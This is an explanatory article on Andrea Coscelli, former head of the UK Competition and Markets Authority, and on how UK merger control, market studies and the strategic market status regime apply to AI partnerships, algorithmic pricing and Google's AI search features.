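# Andrea Coscelli on competition-law tools and international coordination for AI

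## Who Andrea Coscelli is and what he has said about algorithms and AI

Andrea Coscelli is an economist who ran the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's competition and consumer watchdog, from 2016 to July 2022. He now heads the European practice of Keystone, a consultancy that advises technology companies, governments and law firms. While he ran it, the CMA turned much of its attention to Google, Facebook and other large digital platforms, and Coscelli argued for changes in how authorities review mergers and control the conduct of powerful firms. Most of those arguments predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released four months after he left. In 2026 he published an article on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) and its place in merger reviews.

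### Career

Coscelli earned a doctorate in economics at Stanford and worked for the consultancies Lexecon and Charles River Associates. In 2003, according to the conference organiser Informa Connect, he founded the Association of Competition Economics with John Fingleton and Patrick Rey. He moved to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, as a director of economics. In 2013 he joined the board of the CMA, where he headed the directorate that handled mergers, market inquiries and regulated sectors. He became acting chief executive in 2016, succeeding Alex Chisholm. The Business Secretary, Greg Clark, made the appointment permanent the following year, according to CPI's *UK Business Secretary Appoints CEO for CMA*.

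In his farewell post, *Andrea Coscelli reflects on his time at the CMA* (2022), he wrote that the authority had grown by more than half and saved consumers £7 billion in three years, which is the CMA's own figure. The highlights he listed included the 2019 decision to block the merger of the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Asda, and the creation of a Digital Markets Unit to oversee powerful technology firms.

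He joined Keystone on 3 January 2023 as partner and co-head of its European practice. The trade publication Global Competition Review now lists him as senior partner and head of Europe. Before he could start, he needed advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vets the jobs that ministers and senior officials take after public service. ACOBA's letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2022), names Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Uber and Pfizer among the companies Keystone had worked for. The committee thought the job was unlikely to be a reward for past decisions, since Coscelli had made none specific to Keystone. It worried more about his inside knowledge and his influence with former staff, so it imposed a six-month wait from 24 June 2022, when the CMA had taken him off its most sensitive technology and pharmaceutical cases. For two years after leaving the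 CMA, he could not lobby it or advise on any matter it had considered under him.

Those two years ended in July 2024. Since then he has written as a partner in a firm whose clients have a commercial interest in how authorities treat technology companies, which is a reason to read that work with some caution. He gave his speeches up to July 2022 as head of the CMA, a public body, so they set out its position as much as his own.

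### What a competition authority does

The CMA investigates mergers, cartels and unfair trading practices. It can also examine an entire market in which competition seems to work badly, and it advises government on competition. All of this work concerns market power, a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen its service without losing enough customers to make that unprofitable. The only café in an airport terminal has much more of it than a café on a street full of cafés. The CMA has told the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that network effects (a service gains value as more people join it), economies of scale and incumbents' data can all entrench market power in digital markets.

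A competition authority can punish or stop conduct after the fact, case by case (ex post enforcement), or set rules in advance that powerful firms must follow whether or not anyone has proved harm (ex ante regulation). Merger review falls between the two, because the authority judges a single deal but has to predict its effects. Coscelli warned against detailed ex ante rules in 2016, but by 2020 he was calling for regulation of the largest platforms.

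The same concerns now arise over foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and that other firms can adapt to many uses. A company that controls one of the few good models, or the computing power behind it, could gain power over everyone who builds on it. The CMA took up the subject after Coscelli left. According to *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*, by the law firm Linklaters, the CMA used its April 2024 report to describe a web of partnerships and investments linking large technology firms to model developers, and asked whether these made existing problems worse.

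### Pricing software and the poster cartel

Coscelli had discussed algorithms well before that, in a speech of September 2016, when he was still acting chief executive. He drew on a case that his staff had just closed. Trod and GB eye both sold posters of pop stars such as Justin Bieber and One Direction on Amazon's UK site, and GB eye was also a wholesaler that supplied Trod. According to *Price-fixing*, an account of the case by the law firm Travers Smith, the dispute began when Trod complained that GB eye was undercutting it and argued that a wholesaler had no interest in undermining its own customers.

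The two firms then agreed to stop competing on price. According to the CMA's decision, neither firm would undercut the other when no third seller on Amazon was cheaper. The arrangement began by March 2011 and lasted until at least July 2015, the decision found.

Many online sellers use repricing programs, which watch rivals' offers and change the seller's own price by rules the seller has chosen. Two programs set to be the cheapest will push a price down step by step. Trod and GB eye each configured their software to carry out the agreement, as the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames* explains, so the programs stopped undercutting each other. The exception for cheaper third sellers made commercial sense because it let both firms respond when an outsider threatened to take their sales.

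GB eye eventually reported the cartel, and the CMA gave the company immunity. The CMA fined Trod £163,371, after a 20% discount for settling. Trod's managing director, Daniel Aston, agreed not to serve as a director of any UK company for five years.

The case was fairly easy legally because people had made the agreement and the software only executed it. In the speech, Coscelli said authorities had to stay alert to the covert use of such software to distort markets, particularly as "self-learning" technologies spread. He also endorsed a remark by Bill Baer, then a senior US antitrust official, that a price-fixing deal deserves the same treatment whether the parties strike it in a smoke-filled room or carry it out through complex algorithms.

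That principle covers firms that use an algorithm to collude. It does not settle what happens if two learning programs, each set only to maximise profit, both arrive at high prices without any agreement. The CMA's finding against Trod and GB eye rested on an "agreement and/or concerted practice", and an authority might find neither in such a case. Coscelli did not say in 2016 how the law should deal with it. The problem is still open, and a 2025 OECD paper lists the attribution of liability and the implications of AI agents that act on a user's behalf among subjects for further research.

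He also did not treat pricing technology as suspect in itself. His other example in 2016 was the price comparison website, which had brought new competition to car insurance by making it easy to compare policies and switch. Later, some of these sites restricted competition by signing contracts that stopped insurers from offering lower prices on other platforms, and the CMA found that premiums rose as a result.

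### Explaining and auditing algorithms

By October 2020 his concern had widened to the algorithms that businesses run on their own services. In *Digital Markets*, a keynote to the Fordham Competition Law Institute's annual conference, he said the CMA considered it "not acceptable" for firms to be unable to explain what their algorithms produce. He expected the issue to become more important as large datasets, cloud computing and machine learning spread. He added that the CMA would consider how requirements for explainability and auditability might work in practice.

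Explainability and auditability are separate demands. Explainability means that the firm can give reasons for an output, for instance why one hotel appears above another in search results. Auditability means that an outsider can examine the system and check how it behaves. Both are simple for a repricing program of the kind Trod used, because the explanation is the rule that the seller typed in. If a system has learned its behaviour from data, its developer can describe the training data and the goal but may still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Foundation models are an extreme case, and no developer could fully meet a strict duty to explain their every output today. An audit is easier, because an examiner can submit thousands of test queries and look for a pattern, such as a platform favouring its own products, without knowing how the system works internally. Coscelli did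 not choose between a strict and a loose version of the duty, so his 2020 statement is best read as a general principle that still needed a specific rule.

An authority also needs staff who can run such tests. The CMA had set up a Data, Technology and Analytics (DaTA) unit, and Coscelli told the conference that its staff differed markedly from the authority's usual recruits. Some had doctorates in physics or applied mathematics, and a Behavioural Hub within the unit employed psychologists. In the CMA's investigation of fake online reviews, they helped to identify patterns of behaviour that pointed to false content. The unit also studied how firms' algorithms might harm consumers and competition. In the same speech, Coscelli announced a paper on the subject and invited companies and researchers to help develop ways to investigate and remedy such harms. The CMA published the paper in January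 2021.

He continued to regard this recruitment as one of the main changes of his tenure. In a 2022 podcast reported by CPI, he said the CMA was in a better position than when he took over. The work continued after he left. In April 2024 the CMA appointed Karen Croxson as its first Chief Data, Technology and Insight Officer. Her remit includes all the CMA's work on AI, according to *The Competition Law & Artificial Intelligence Summit* by the event organiser ThoughtLeaders4.

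### Generative AI

Since joining Keystone, Coscelli has discussed generative AI on a panel in London on 29 September, apparently in 2025, with Jonathan Kanter and Doha Mekki, both former heads of the US Justice Department's antitrust division. The economist Susan Athey gave the keynote. Keystone's *Live from London* reports the speakers' views jointly. They expected several global players to shape AI, because customers' needs are too varied for one product and because rival countries will promote their own systems. They also saw a risk of monopolisation and wanted antitrust authorities to act in time. It is unclear whether Coscelli himself was more optimistic or more worried.

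Coscelli's own position is clearer in *Generative AI and Competitive Disruption*, an article he wrote with Chissell and two other Keystone colleagues, which CPI published on 28 April 2026. It starts with a fall in share prices. Early that year the AI developer Anthropic launched its Opus 4.6 model and added legal, marketing and finance features to its Claude Cowork tool. Within about a week Thomson Reuters lost 20% of its market value, the London Stock Exchange Group 12% and the advertising company Publicis about 10%. If AI is about to expose established firms to new rivals, a merger between two of them may harm competition less than their market shares suggest. According to the article, whether that follows depends on which costs AI reduces and who gets the savings.

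The simplest case is fixed operating costs, such as accounting and administration, which a firm has to pay however little it sells. A company with fixed costs F, price p and unit cost c breaks even when it sells F/(p − c) units. In a hypothetical example, a company with fixed costs of £1 million and a margin of £10 a unit has to sell 100,000 units to break even. If AI cuts its fixed costs to £600,000, it has to sell only 60,000. Smaller firms can then survive, entry becomes easier, and a merger is less worrying. But if only firms with large stores of proprietary data can make these savings, AI strengthens the leading firms.

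Marginal cost, the c in the formula, works in a similar way. When it falls for every firm, prices should fall too, provided firms pass the savings on. But a firm that is alone in having lower costs may be able to price low enough to keep newcomers out.

Research and development is the least intuitive of the three, because cheaper research can make entry harder. Here Coscelli and his colleagues rely on the economist John Sutton, who studied costs that firms choose to incur and cannot recover. When customers care strongly about quality, cheaper research encourages each firm to do more of it to win a larger market share. Total spending rises, and a newcomer has to match it. The escalation slows only if extra research stops yielding much improvement. A merger in such a market could raise the barriers to entry further, or create a second firm large enough to keep up with the leader.

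The framework yields no general presumption for or against mergers, and the OECD paper likewise found that AI's effect on competition depends heavily on the sector, firms' size and their access to inputs. Much therefore depends on evidence, which the article handles less convincingly. Its signs of AI-driven competition include falling share prices after a product launch, venture capital investment and heavy spending on AI by incumbents. A fall in share price shows that investors expect lower profits, but not that the new competition will arrive soon enough or in the market where two firms want to merge. Heavy spending by incumbents is ambiguous on the article's own reasoning, since it could also be part of an arms race that shuts out newcomers. Coscelli and his colleagues accept that prediction will be difficult within the timeframe of a merger inquiry, and that any new entry must be lasting,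 market-wide and safe from restricted access to the inputs that AI tools need. They conclude that merging companies should provide detailed economic evidence, which Keystone sells as a service.

The article deals with firms that use AI, mostly outside the technology sector. It leaves out technology companies' investments in AI, which it describes as well covered elsewhere. Coscelli's earlier reasoning about Google and Facebook can be applied to deals between large technology firms and model developers, but this is an inference from his views on platforms.

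Authorities have barely begun to test the argument he does make. Coscelli and his colleagues found only one CMA merger review outside the technology sector that mentioned uses of generative AI. That review, of the merger between the picture libraries Getty Images and Shutterstock, mentioned them only briefly. The US Justice Department cleared the deal without conditions in February 2026. According to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), this was partly because the department saw AI image generators as a real and growing source of competition. The CMA cleared the deal in May with conditions. In June it consulted on new guidance about the benefits merging firms may claim. In *UK Competition and Markets Authority opens consultation on merger efficiencies guidance* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke interprets the draft as a sign that the CMA is more willing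 to credit gains from innovation, even when the outcome is uncertain.

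## Merger control and the case for acting under uncertainty

In their 2026 article, Coscelli and his Keystone colleagues asked merging companies for better evidence about how AI will change a market. In February 2021, as head of the CMA, he gave the Bannerman lecture online in association with the Australian competition authority. In it, he answered the harder question of what an authority should do about a merger when good evidence does not exist yet.

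In the lecture published as *Ahead of the curve*, Coscelli addressed the principle that authorities should hold back when in doubt, which had influenced them for two or three decades. Blocking harmless or useful deals (over-enforcement) may discourage investment and innovation. Some go further and argue that wrongly allowing a deal does less harm than wrongly blocking one, a view he traced to the American judge Frank Easterbrook. On this view, if the merged firm raises its prices, its high profits attract competitors and the market corrects itself, whereas a mistaken ban can stand for years.

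### The argument of the lecture

Coscelli thought this reasoning failed in many digital markets. Network effects can quickly tip them towards monopoly, leaving rivals without the users they need to survive. Market forces are then unlikely to reverse the tipping, and an antitrust case often comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. Letting a harmful deal through (under-enforcement) is therefore also a serious risk, which an authority has to weigh against the risk of blocking a good one. He wanted authorities to reduce uncertainty where they could, but said that its presence "cannot preclude us from acting".

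The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and it is modest because it leaves open how many more deals authorities should block. However, the premises are open to question, and Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 bears on two of them. In December 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to undo the purchase, and a judge ruled only in November 2025, which supports the premise that enforcement is slow. But the commission lost because it had not shown that Meta, as Facebook is now called, still held a monopoly despite competition from TikTok and YouTube. The market had evidently corrected itself to some extent, although weak competition may have harmed users in the meantime.

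The case for acting under uncertainty assumes that markets will tip, which is doubtful for AI. A chatbot does not become much more useful to one person because others use it. In its 2025 analysis *Open and shut?*, the law firm Macfarlanes thought it was not yet clear that any one developer of foundation models had gained enough market power to justify special regulation. If these markets do tip, the cause is more likely to be scarce computing power or privileged access to data and customers.

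### Four hundred acquisitions

As evidence of past leniency, Coscelli cited a figure made well known by the 2019 Furman Review, an independent report to the UK government on digital competition. The five largest digital firms made about 400 acquisitions worldwide between 2008 and 2018, and no authority blocked any of them. Coscelli found it "very hard" to look at that number and the state of the markets and conclude that authorities had struck the right balance.

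The fact that authorities blocked none of the 400 deals doesn't show how many of them harmed anyone. Prohibitions are rare in every sector. If authorities normally blocked one deal in 250, they would block one or two out of 400 on average, and none about a fifth of the time. Authorities also never examined most of the 400. Companies do not have to notify mergers in the UK, and many purchases of small firms fell below the notification thresholds elsewhere. The figure is good evidence that these deals received little scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that authorities decided them wrongly.

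Studies of individual deals can be more informative. In a 2019 study commissioned by the CMA, the Italian economics consultancy Lear re-examined past decisions, including the UK clearances of Facebook/Instagram and of Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze. Lear thought both might have been missed opportunities for a challenger to emerge, but could not establish what would have happened without the mergers. It also found that about 60% of the companies that Google, Amazon and Facebook bought between 2008 and 2018 were no more than four years old. Companies that young have little sales history, so their market shares are a poor guide to what they might become.

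In his October 2020 Fordham speech, Coscelli cited 2012 emails, just released by a US congressional committee, in which Mark Zuckerberg treated removing a competitive threat as a main reason for buying Instagram. The Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor, had not seen the emails when it cleared the deal at Phase 1, the short first stage of a UK review. Coscelli said it was "not clear" that the office would have cleared the deal without an in-depth Phase 2 investigation if it had seen them. He did not say that the deal should have been blocked. The emails are strong evidence of what Facebook wanted, but weaker evidence that Instagram, then a company of 13 people, would have become a serious rival by itself.

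The CMA responded by changing the evidence it examined. By 2020 it was prepared to demand large volumes of internal documents even at Phase 1, and it was considering compulsory witness interviews more often. It also studied how buyers had valued their targets, as in Google's purchase of the data-analysis company Looker. If a buyer pays far more than a company's own prospects justify, it may be paying partly to remove a competitor.

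Facebook's purchase of Giphy, a library of short looping animations, tested this approach. Facebook completed the deal in 2020 without notifying the CMA, which opened an investigation on its own initiative. In November 2021 the CMA ordered Facebook to sell Giphy. It found that Facebook could cut off or worsen rivals' access to the animations. Giphy had also sold advertising in the United States until Facebook closed that business, and the CMA thought Giphy might have grown into a competitor in Britain. A tribunal upheld the CMA on all but one procedural point. In 2023 Facebook, by then renamed Meta, sold Giphy to Shutterstock for $53 million, far less than it had paid.

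The law kept the chief executive out of in-depth merger rulings, so an independent panel made that decision. It is part of the CMA's record under Coscelli, not his personal record. It also complicates his argument for a lower standard of proof, because the panel blocked the deal under the ordinary standard, partly over competition that had not yet arrived in the UK.

### The cost of each mistake

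At Phase 2 the ordinary standard is "more likely than not". The CMA may act only if it puts the chance of a substantial lessening of competition above 50%. An invented example, which is not Coscelli's, shows the difficulty. A large platform wants to buy a young company, and there is a 30% chance that the deal will remove a future rival, at a cost to consumers of £1 billion. If the deal is harmless, blocking it wastes £200 million of benefits. The expected losses are:

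- if the CMA allows the deal, 0.3 × £1 billion = £300 million;
- if the CMA blocks the deal, 0.7 × £200 million = £140 million.

Blocking is better by £160 million on average, but the CMA has to allow the deal. More generally, if p is the probability of harm, H the size of the harm and C the cost of blocking a harmless deal, blocking has the lower expected loss when pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + H). In the example, this threshold is 200/1,200, or about 17%. A 50% threshold minimises expected losses only when H and C are equal.

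The Furman Review had proposed a similar calculation, called "balance of harms", in which the CMA would weigh the scale of the possible harm as well as its likelihood. Coscelli recommended a cruder and narrower change, a lower standard of proof that would apply only to acquisitions by the most powerful platforms. That could have allowed the CMA to act on a 30% risk, but the required probability would not have changed with the scale of the possible harm.

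Critics object that nobody knows these numbers. An authority cannot measure the chance that a three-year-old company will one day challenge Google, and a modest change in the guesses reverses the answer. If the harm is £400 million instead of £1 billion, the expected loss from allowing the deal falls to £120 million and the CMA should clear it. Critics also argue that prohibitions may deter people from starting companies, because founders and their investors often hope to sell to a large firm. If every prohibition discouraged investment worth £160 million, the advantage of blocking in the example would disappear.

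These objections are good reasons to distrust a precise calculation, but they do not justify 50%, which also rests on a guess that the two mistakes are equally harmful. The effect on investment is uncertain in both size and direction, since a start-up that expects it can sell to the market leader may design its product to please that buyer instead of competing with it. Coscelli's lecture offered no estimate of the net effect, and without one the case for a particular lower standard is incomplete.

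### The proposals for SMS firms

Coscelli wanted the extra caution to apply to companies with strategic market status (SMS), a UK designation for firms with entrenched power in a digital activity. In the Fordham speech, he said the CMA was considering a separate merger regime for these companies. They might have to notify the CMA of all their deals, with limited exemptions, and the regime would have its own thresholds for review. The CMA would still ask whether a deal substantially lessened competition, but it could apply a more cautious standard of proof. He also allowed for a separate assessment of other concerns, such as data protection. By the time of the Bannerman lecture, the CMA had formally recommended the lower standard to ministers.

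The government consulted on a version of these ideas in 2021. Its proposal would have lowered the Phase 2 test for SMS firms from "more likely than not" to a "realistic prospect" of harm, the test the CMA already applies at Phase 1. Many technology companies and lawyers warned of over-enforcement and lost investment. Opponents of a separate threshold added that nobody could show the existing system had missed any recent merger. Leading academics supported the lower standard, and some respondents wanted the government to go further.

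The UK government replied in May 2022, two months before Coscelli left, in *A new pro-competition regime for digital markets*. Ministers dropped the lower standard, which they described as a significant change without sufficient evidence. They also gave up separate thresholds for SMS firms, because respondents had warned about running two sets of rules, and promised a new threshold for all companies.

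The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers (DMCC) Act 2024 kept a narrower version of the duty to report. An SMS firm must tell the CMA before it completes a deal that takes its stake to 15% or more, or past 25% or 50%, if the deal is worth at least £25 million and the target has a link to the UK. The firm must then wait five working days after the CMA accepts the report before completing the deal. This addresses the problem in the Giphy case, where a powerful buyer completed its purchase before the CMA had looked at it. But if the CMA takes the deal to Phase 2, it must meet the same standard of proof as in any other merger.

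### Which deals the CMA can review

The standard of proof matters only once the CMA has jurisdiction to review a deal, which usually requires the buyer to gain at least material influence over the target's policy. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Government Proposes Reset of the UK's Competition Regime* (2026), this usually takes a stake of 25%, or less if the investor also has, for example, a board seat. Many other countries require "decisive influence", which is harder to show.

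The deal must also meet one of three tests. The DMCC Act set the current thresholds, which have applied since January 2025. The last column of the table shows how the tests apply to a hypothetical London start-up that makes an AI coding assistant and earns £2 million a year in the UK.

| Test | Requirement | Purchase of the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million | Not met |
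| Share of supply | The firms together supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, the deal increases that share, and at least one firm has UK turnover above £10 million | Met only if the buyer is in the same business and together they reach 25% |
| Hybrid | One firm has at least 33% of some good or service in the UK and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK | Met if the buyer is large enough, even without an overlap |

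A cloud company with 40% of a UK market and billions of pounds in UK sales would meet the hybrid test. Before 2025 the CMA would have had to find an overlap. CMS's *Wide-ranging changes proposed to the UK mergers and markets regimes* cites the drug company Roche's purchase of Spark Therapeutics as a case where the CMA read its powers very broadly to find one. Spark had no UK sales, so the CMA counted its UK staff and patents instead.

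Ministers promised the hybrid test in 2022. They had first proposed a turnover figure of £100 million, according to Slaughter and May, and in return for the new test they expected the CMA to apply its older ones "more predictably". A company powerful enough to be given strategic market status (SMS) will usually meet the hybrid test, so Coscelli lost little when the government dropped his separate thresholds. An AI start-up's low turnover no longer prevents the CMA from reviewing its purchase by such a company.

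### AI partnerships

Large technology companies have often invested in AI developers, or hired their staff, without buying the whole business. The CMA's main difficulty has been showing that the investor gained enough control.

The CMA began to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had pressed for his return. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, as Macfarlanes explain. It had not investigated at the time, and the deadline had long passed. It could now review the partnership only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, the ability to determine OpenAI's policy by itself.

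Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI. Its vetoes were those of a typical financial investor, and in July 2024 it gave up the right to appoint a board observer, which it had held for only seven months. Its practical influence was much greater. Internal documents showed Microsoft using its position to shape OpenAI's commercial policy, and for years it had been the exclusive provider of most of the computing power OpenAI needed. It also held an exclusive licence, with some exceptions, to OpenAI's intellectual property.

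OpenAI had nevertheless acted against Microsoft's apparent interests. It negotiated with Apple to put ChatGPT features on Apple's devices and released features that worked with Google Drive, a competitor to Microsoft's OneDrive. In January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusive arrangement for computing. In March 2025, after 15 months, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it, and closed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

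The CMA therefore never tested the harms it was concerned about, such as Microsoft restricting competitors' access to OpenAI's models. Its head of mergers, Joel Bamford, warned against reading the outcome as "a clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The campaign group Foxglove blamed political pressure on the CMA, but the evidence of OpenAI's independence gives the decision a plausible legal basis.

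The case supports Coscelli's point about acting early, but it is also awkward for him because he was running the CMA when the chance to review the partnership passed. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, and a lower standard of proof would have made little difference if nobody saw a reason to investigate. A longer deadline might have helped, but it would have left investors unsure for years whether their deals were safe.

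In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of the team at another developer, Inflection, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and took a licence to its technology. Microsoft now had the people and know-how that made the business valuable, so it did not need influence over the company that remained. The CMA treated the team and its know-how as an enterprise in their own right and found that it had jurisdiction. It cleared the deal at Phase 1 in September 2024. Inflection's chatbot had a very small share of UK use and had failed to sustain its growth, whereas Instagram was growing fast when Facebook bought it.

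The CMA found that it had no jurisdiction in three other reviews in 2024. It concluded that Microsoft's €15 million investment in the French developer Mistral did not give it material influence over the company, and neither did Google's partnership with Anthropic. Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the size tests because Anthropic's UK turnover was too low and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25%. The investment would probably have met the hybrid test, which did not yet apply, and the CMA would then have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

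### Plans to narrow the tests

In January 2026 the government proposed to limit the factors the CMA may use to establish jurisdiction. The CMA can currently calculate a share of supply by whatever criterion it considers appropriate. This has let it intervene in deals that companies reasonably thought were outside its reach, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026). A closed list of criteria would replace that discretion, and similar lists would apply to material influence and de facto control. The CMA supported the lists and asked for no further criteria.

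Ministers announced a Competition Reform Bill on 13 May 2026. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) promise clearer jurisdiction tests and more time to agree remedies before a deal goes to Phase 2. The Bill would also give the CMA's board a role in Phase 2 decisions, ending the separation that kept Coscelli out of the Giphy ruling. According to its consultation page, the government was still analysing responses to *Refining our competition regime* at the end of October.

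Lawyers doubt that the lists will restrict the CMA much. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* expects little practical difference because so many factors would remain. Macfarlanes reaches the same view in *Refining the UK competition regime*, an article republished on the legal site Mondaq. The proposed factors for material influence include access to confidential strategic information and "commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements", a category wide enough to cover a contract for computing power. Macfarlanes argues that the CMA would still have had grounds to open its AI partnership inquiries. Passive investors may even face more uncertainty, since many receive strategic information without trying to influence the company.

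## Market studies, strategic market status and interim measures

Merger control can stop a powerful firm from buying a rival, but it doesn't address the power a firm already has. The CMA uses market studies, advance rules for firms with strategic market status (SMS) and interim measures to deal with existing power. Coscelli supported advance rules only after several years in charge of the CMA.

### How his view of regulation changed

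In September 2016 Coscelli warned that detailed ex ante rules risked "ossification and hard-wiring of the status quo". Rules written around today's products tend to suit existing producers, and a newcomer with a different product may be unable to comply. The CMA had recently made a similar argument about proposed minicab rules in London and Liverpool, where it wanted room for new business models. Coscelli thought existing competition law was flexible enough for digital firms and saw no need for a completely new set of rules. He admitted that timing was difficult, because an authority could discourage useful innovation by acting too early or find the victims already out of business if it waited too long.

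Four years later, in the Fordham speech, Coscelli said that "the case for regulation is clearly made". He argued that the largest platforms had substantial and lasting market power, protected by network effects. They could also leverage it, using their strength in one market to win another. A search engine, for instance, might start its own hotel-booking service and show it above its rivals'. Some platforms also absorbed neighbouring services to protect their core business, a strategy economists call envelopment. He said existing tools were "clearly not sufficient" to deal with any of this.

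The argument depends on the last premise, because lasting power would not justify a new regime if existing law could control it. Coscelli mostly asserted this premise rather than arguing for it. Some evidence supported him. For example, the European Commission began its case about Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010 and did not reach a decision until 2017. But the CMA had little experience of such cases, since the Commission handled the biggest ones while the UK was in the EU. The CMA had also used an existing power to order the largest banks to let customers share their account data with other firms. In the same speech, Coscelli praised the result, Open Banking, which had just passed two million users. A better reason for a new regime is that platforms constantly redesign their products, so a single order soon goes out of date, while a standing regulator can revise its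 rules.

He kept some of his earlier principles. The CMA would still decide where to step in based on market power and its potential abuse, and would still use case law to guide its analysis of effects. He accepted, for example, that a platform's preference for its own products can sometimes benefit competition. The rules he wanted would also apply only to a few firms, which partly addresses his own 2016 objection. If the rules failed, he thought structural solutions, such as breaking up a company, might be necessary in some cases.

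### Market studies

A market study examines how a whole market works without accusing any firm of breaking the law. The CMA can compel companies to supply information and has a year to finish. It cannot impose remedies at the end, but it can make recommendations, open cases against individual firms or begin a market investigation, a longer inquiry that can lead to binding orders. In 2016 Coscelli valued this breadth because it allowed the CMA to see what consumers did and then choose the right tool. A study of cloud storage, for instance, had led to action over unfair contract terms.

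The CMA's study of online platforms and digital advertising, which ended in July 2020, changed Coscelli's position more than any other. The CMA found that Google and Facebook were so strong that rivals could not compete with them on equal terms, and it attributed their power largely to the size of their user bases. Advertisers paid about 30% to 40% more on Google than on Microsoft's Bing for the same search terms, and Coscelli expected them to pass the cost on to consumers in the prices of ordinary goods.

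Comparing the same search terms rules out the possibility that the price gap exists because people use Google for more commercially valuable searches. But Google's users may also be more likely to buy something after clicking, which would lead advertisers to bid more for each click even in a competitive market. The price gap is therefore consistent with market power but cannot prove it on its own, and the finding also depended on the CMA's evidence about why users and advertisers had so few alternatives.

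After the study, the CMA recommended a new regulator, though it could have opened a market investigation and tried to impose remedies itself. The recommendation gave the government a detailed case for legislation but left Google and Facebook free to carry on as before until Parliament acted.

The CMA's work on foundation models had an even weaker legal basis. It began in May 2023, after Coscelli's departure, as an initial review under the CMA's general powers, without the formal status of a market study. The CMA was trying to understand the market before it settled, which it had not managed to do with search or social media. By April 2024 it had identified three main risks. Firms that control computing power, data or other inputs might withhold them from competitors. Large companies might use their market power in phones, search or office software to steer customers to their own AI. Partnerships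 between the same few companies might worsen both problems.

The CMA also published six non-binding principles for developers, covering access to inputs, diversity of business models, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. The review had its practical effect through other powers, at first the merger inquiries into AI partnerships. In a July 2026 survey for the law firm Linklaters, Malloch, Green and Rudra describe a wider shift of attention from foundation models to the products built on them. The second of the CMA's three risks, the steering of customers, is the one that SMS rules can address.

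### How strategic market status works

In December 2020 a taskforce led by the CMA, with the communications, privacy and financial regulators, proposed to ministers that the new regime include an enforceable code of conduct for each SMS firm, "pro-competition interventions" to address the sources of the firm's market power, and separate merger rules, which ministers later cut back. The Digital Markets Unit started work in April 2021 without any of these powers. Parliament passed the DMCC Act in May 2024, and the regime came into force in January 2025, two and a half years after Coscelli had left.

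The first step is to designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS). A firm is eligible only if its turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA then has nine months to decide whether the firm has "substantial and entrenched" market power in a digital activity linked to the UK, and a position of strategic significance. A firm can meet the second condition through its size, the number of other businesses that depend on it, or its ability to extend its power into other activities. The CMA must look at least five years ahead. Designation, which is not a finding of wrongdoing, lasts five years and applies only to the particular activity, so a firm can have SMS in search and face no special rules for its other products.

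The CMA can then impose conduct requirements on the firm. Each requirement must promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA must consult on it and show that it is proportionate. If the firm breaks a requirement, the CMA can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The firm has a defence if its conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the harm and no less restrictive conduct would achieve the same benefit. This defence preserves some of the effects analysis that Coscelli wanted to keep.

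Pro-competition interventions are more ambitious than conduct requirements because they deal with the causes of a firm's power as well as its behaviour. A conduct requirement might stop Google from demoting a competitor, but it would not by itself improve the competitor's results. In 2020 Coscelli suggested that Google might have to share data on what people search for and click on, so that other search engines could improve their results, and that Facebook might have to work better with competing social networks. Before intervening, the CMA must investigate whether something is harming competition, which can take up to nine months. It can then order remedies as far-reaching as the sale of part of a business.

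Will Hayter, who leads the regime at the CMA, described its progress in the speech *On track* (2026). He listed conduct requirements, binding commitments and voluntary changes, but no pro-competition intervention. He defended commitments as the best way to settle well-understood problems early, though he said they were only as good as their monitoring and enforcement.

### Where the regime reaches AI

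The CMA has made three designations, one for Google's search services and one each for Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. None covers a foundation model or a chatbot as a digital activity of its own. The CMA's rules apply to AI when a designated firm builds it into an older product or uses that product to favour it, which fits Coscelli's concern about leverage.

Search has the most developed rules. The October 2025 designation covers AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its results, and AI Mode, in which users can ask follow-up questions. It did not include Google's separate Gemini assistant. *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK* (Southern, 2026) describes the first requirement, which the CMA imposed on 3 June 2026. Publishers can now keep their material out of Google's AI features, and Google must attribute the content it uses more clearly.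 Few publishers can do without Google search, so they had little bargaining power when appearing in search results also meant appearing in the summaries. On 17 June the CMA imposed two more requirements, on fair ranking and on people's ability to transfer their data.

A fourth is still pending. In September the CMA (2026) proposed that Google ask people to choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or the Chrome browser, and again every year. AI assistants such as ChatGPT could appear among the options if they met technical and security criteria. Hayter reported that some respondents opposed this, saying assistants do not deliver what people expect from a search engine. The CMA planned to decide by the end of 2026 and was still analysing responses in late October.

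The proposal also points to a difficulty in the regime, which required the CMA to predict in 2025 how competition in search would develop over the next five years, while assistants were improving quickly. If people increasingly use ChatGPT in place of Google, a choice screen without ChatGPT is incomplete, but Google's power in search may also be less entrenched than it looks. The CMA can review a designation early if circumstances change, and that may matter more in search than in any other market it has designated.

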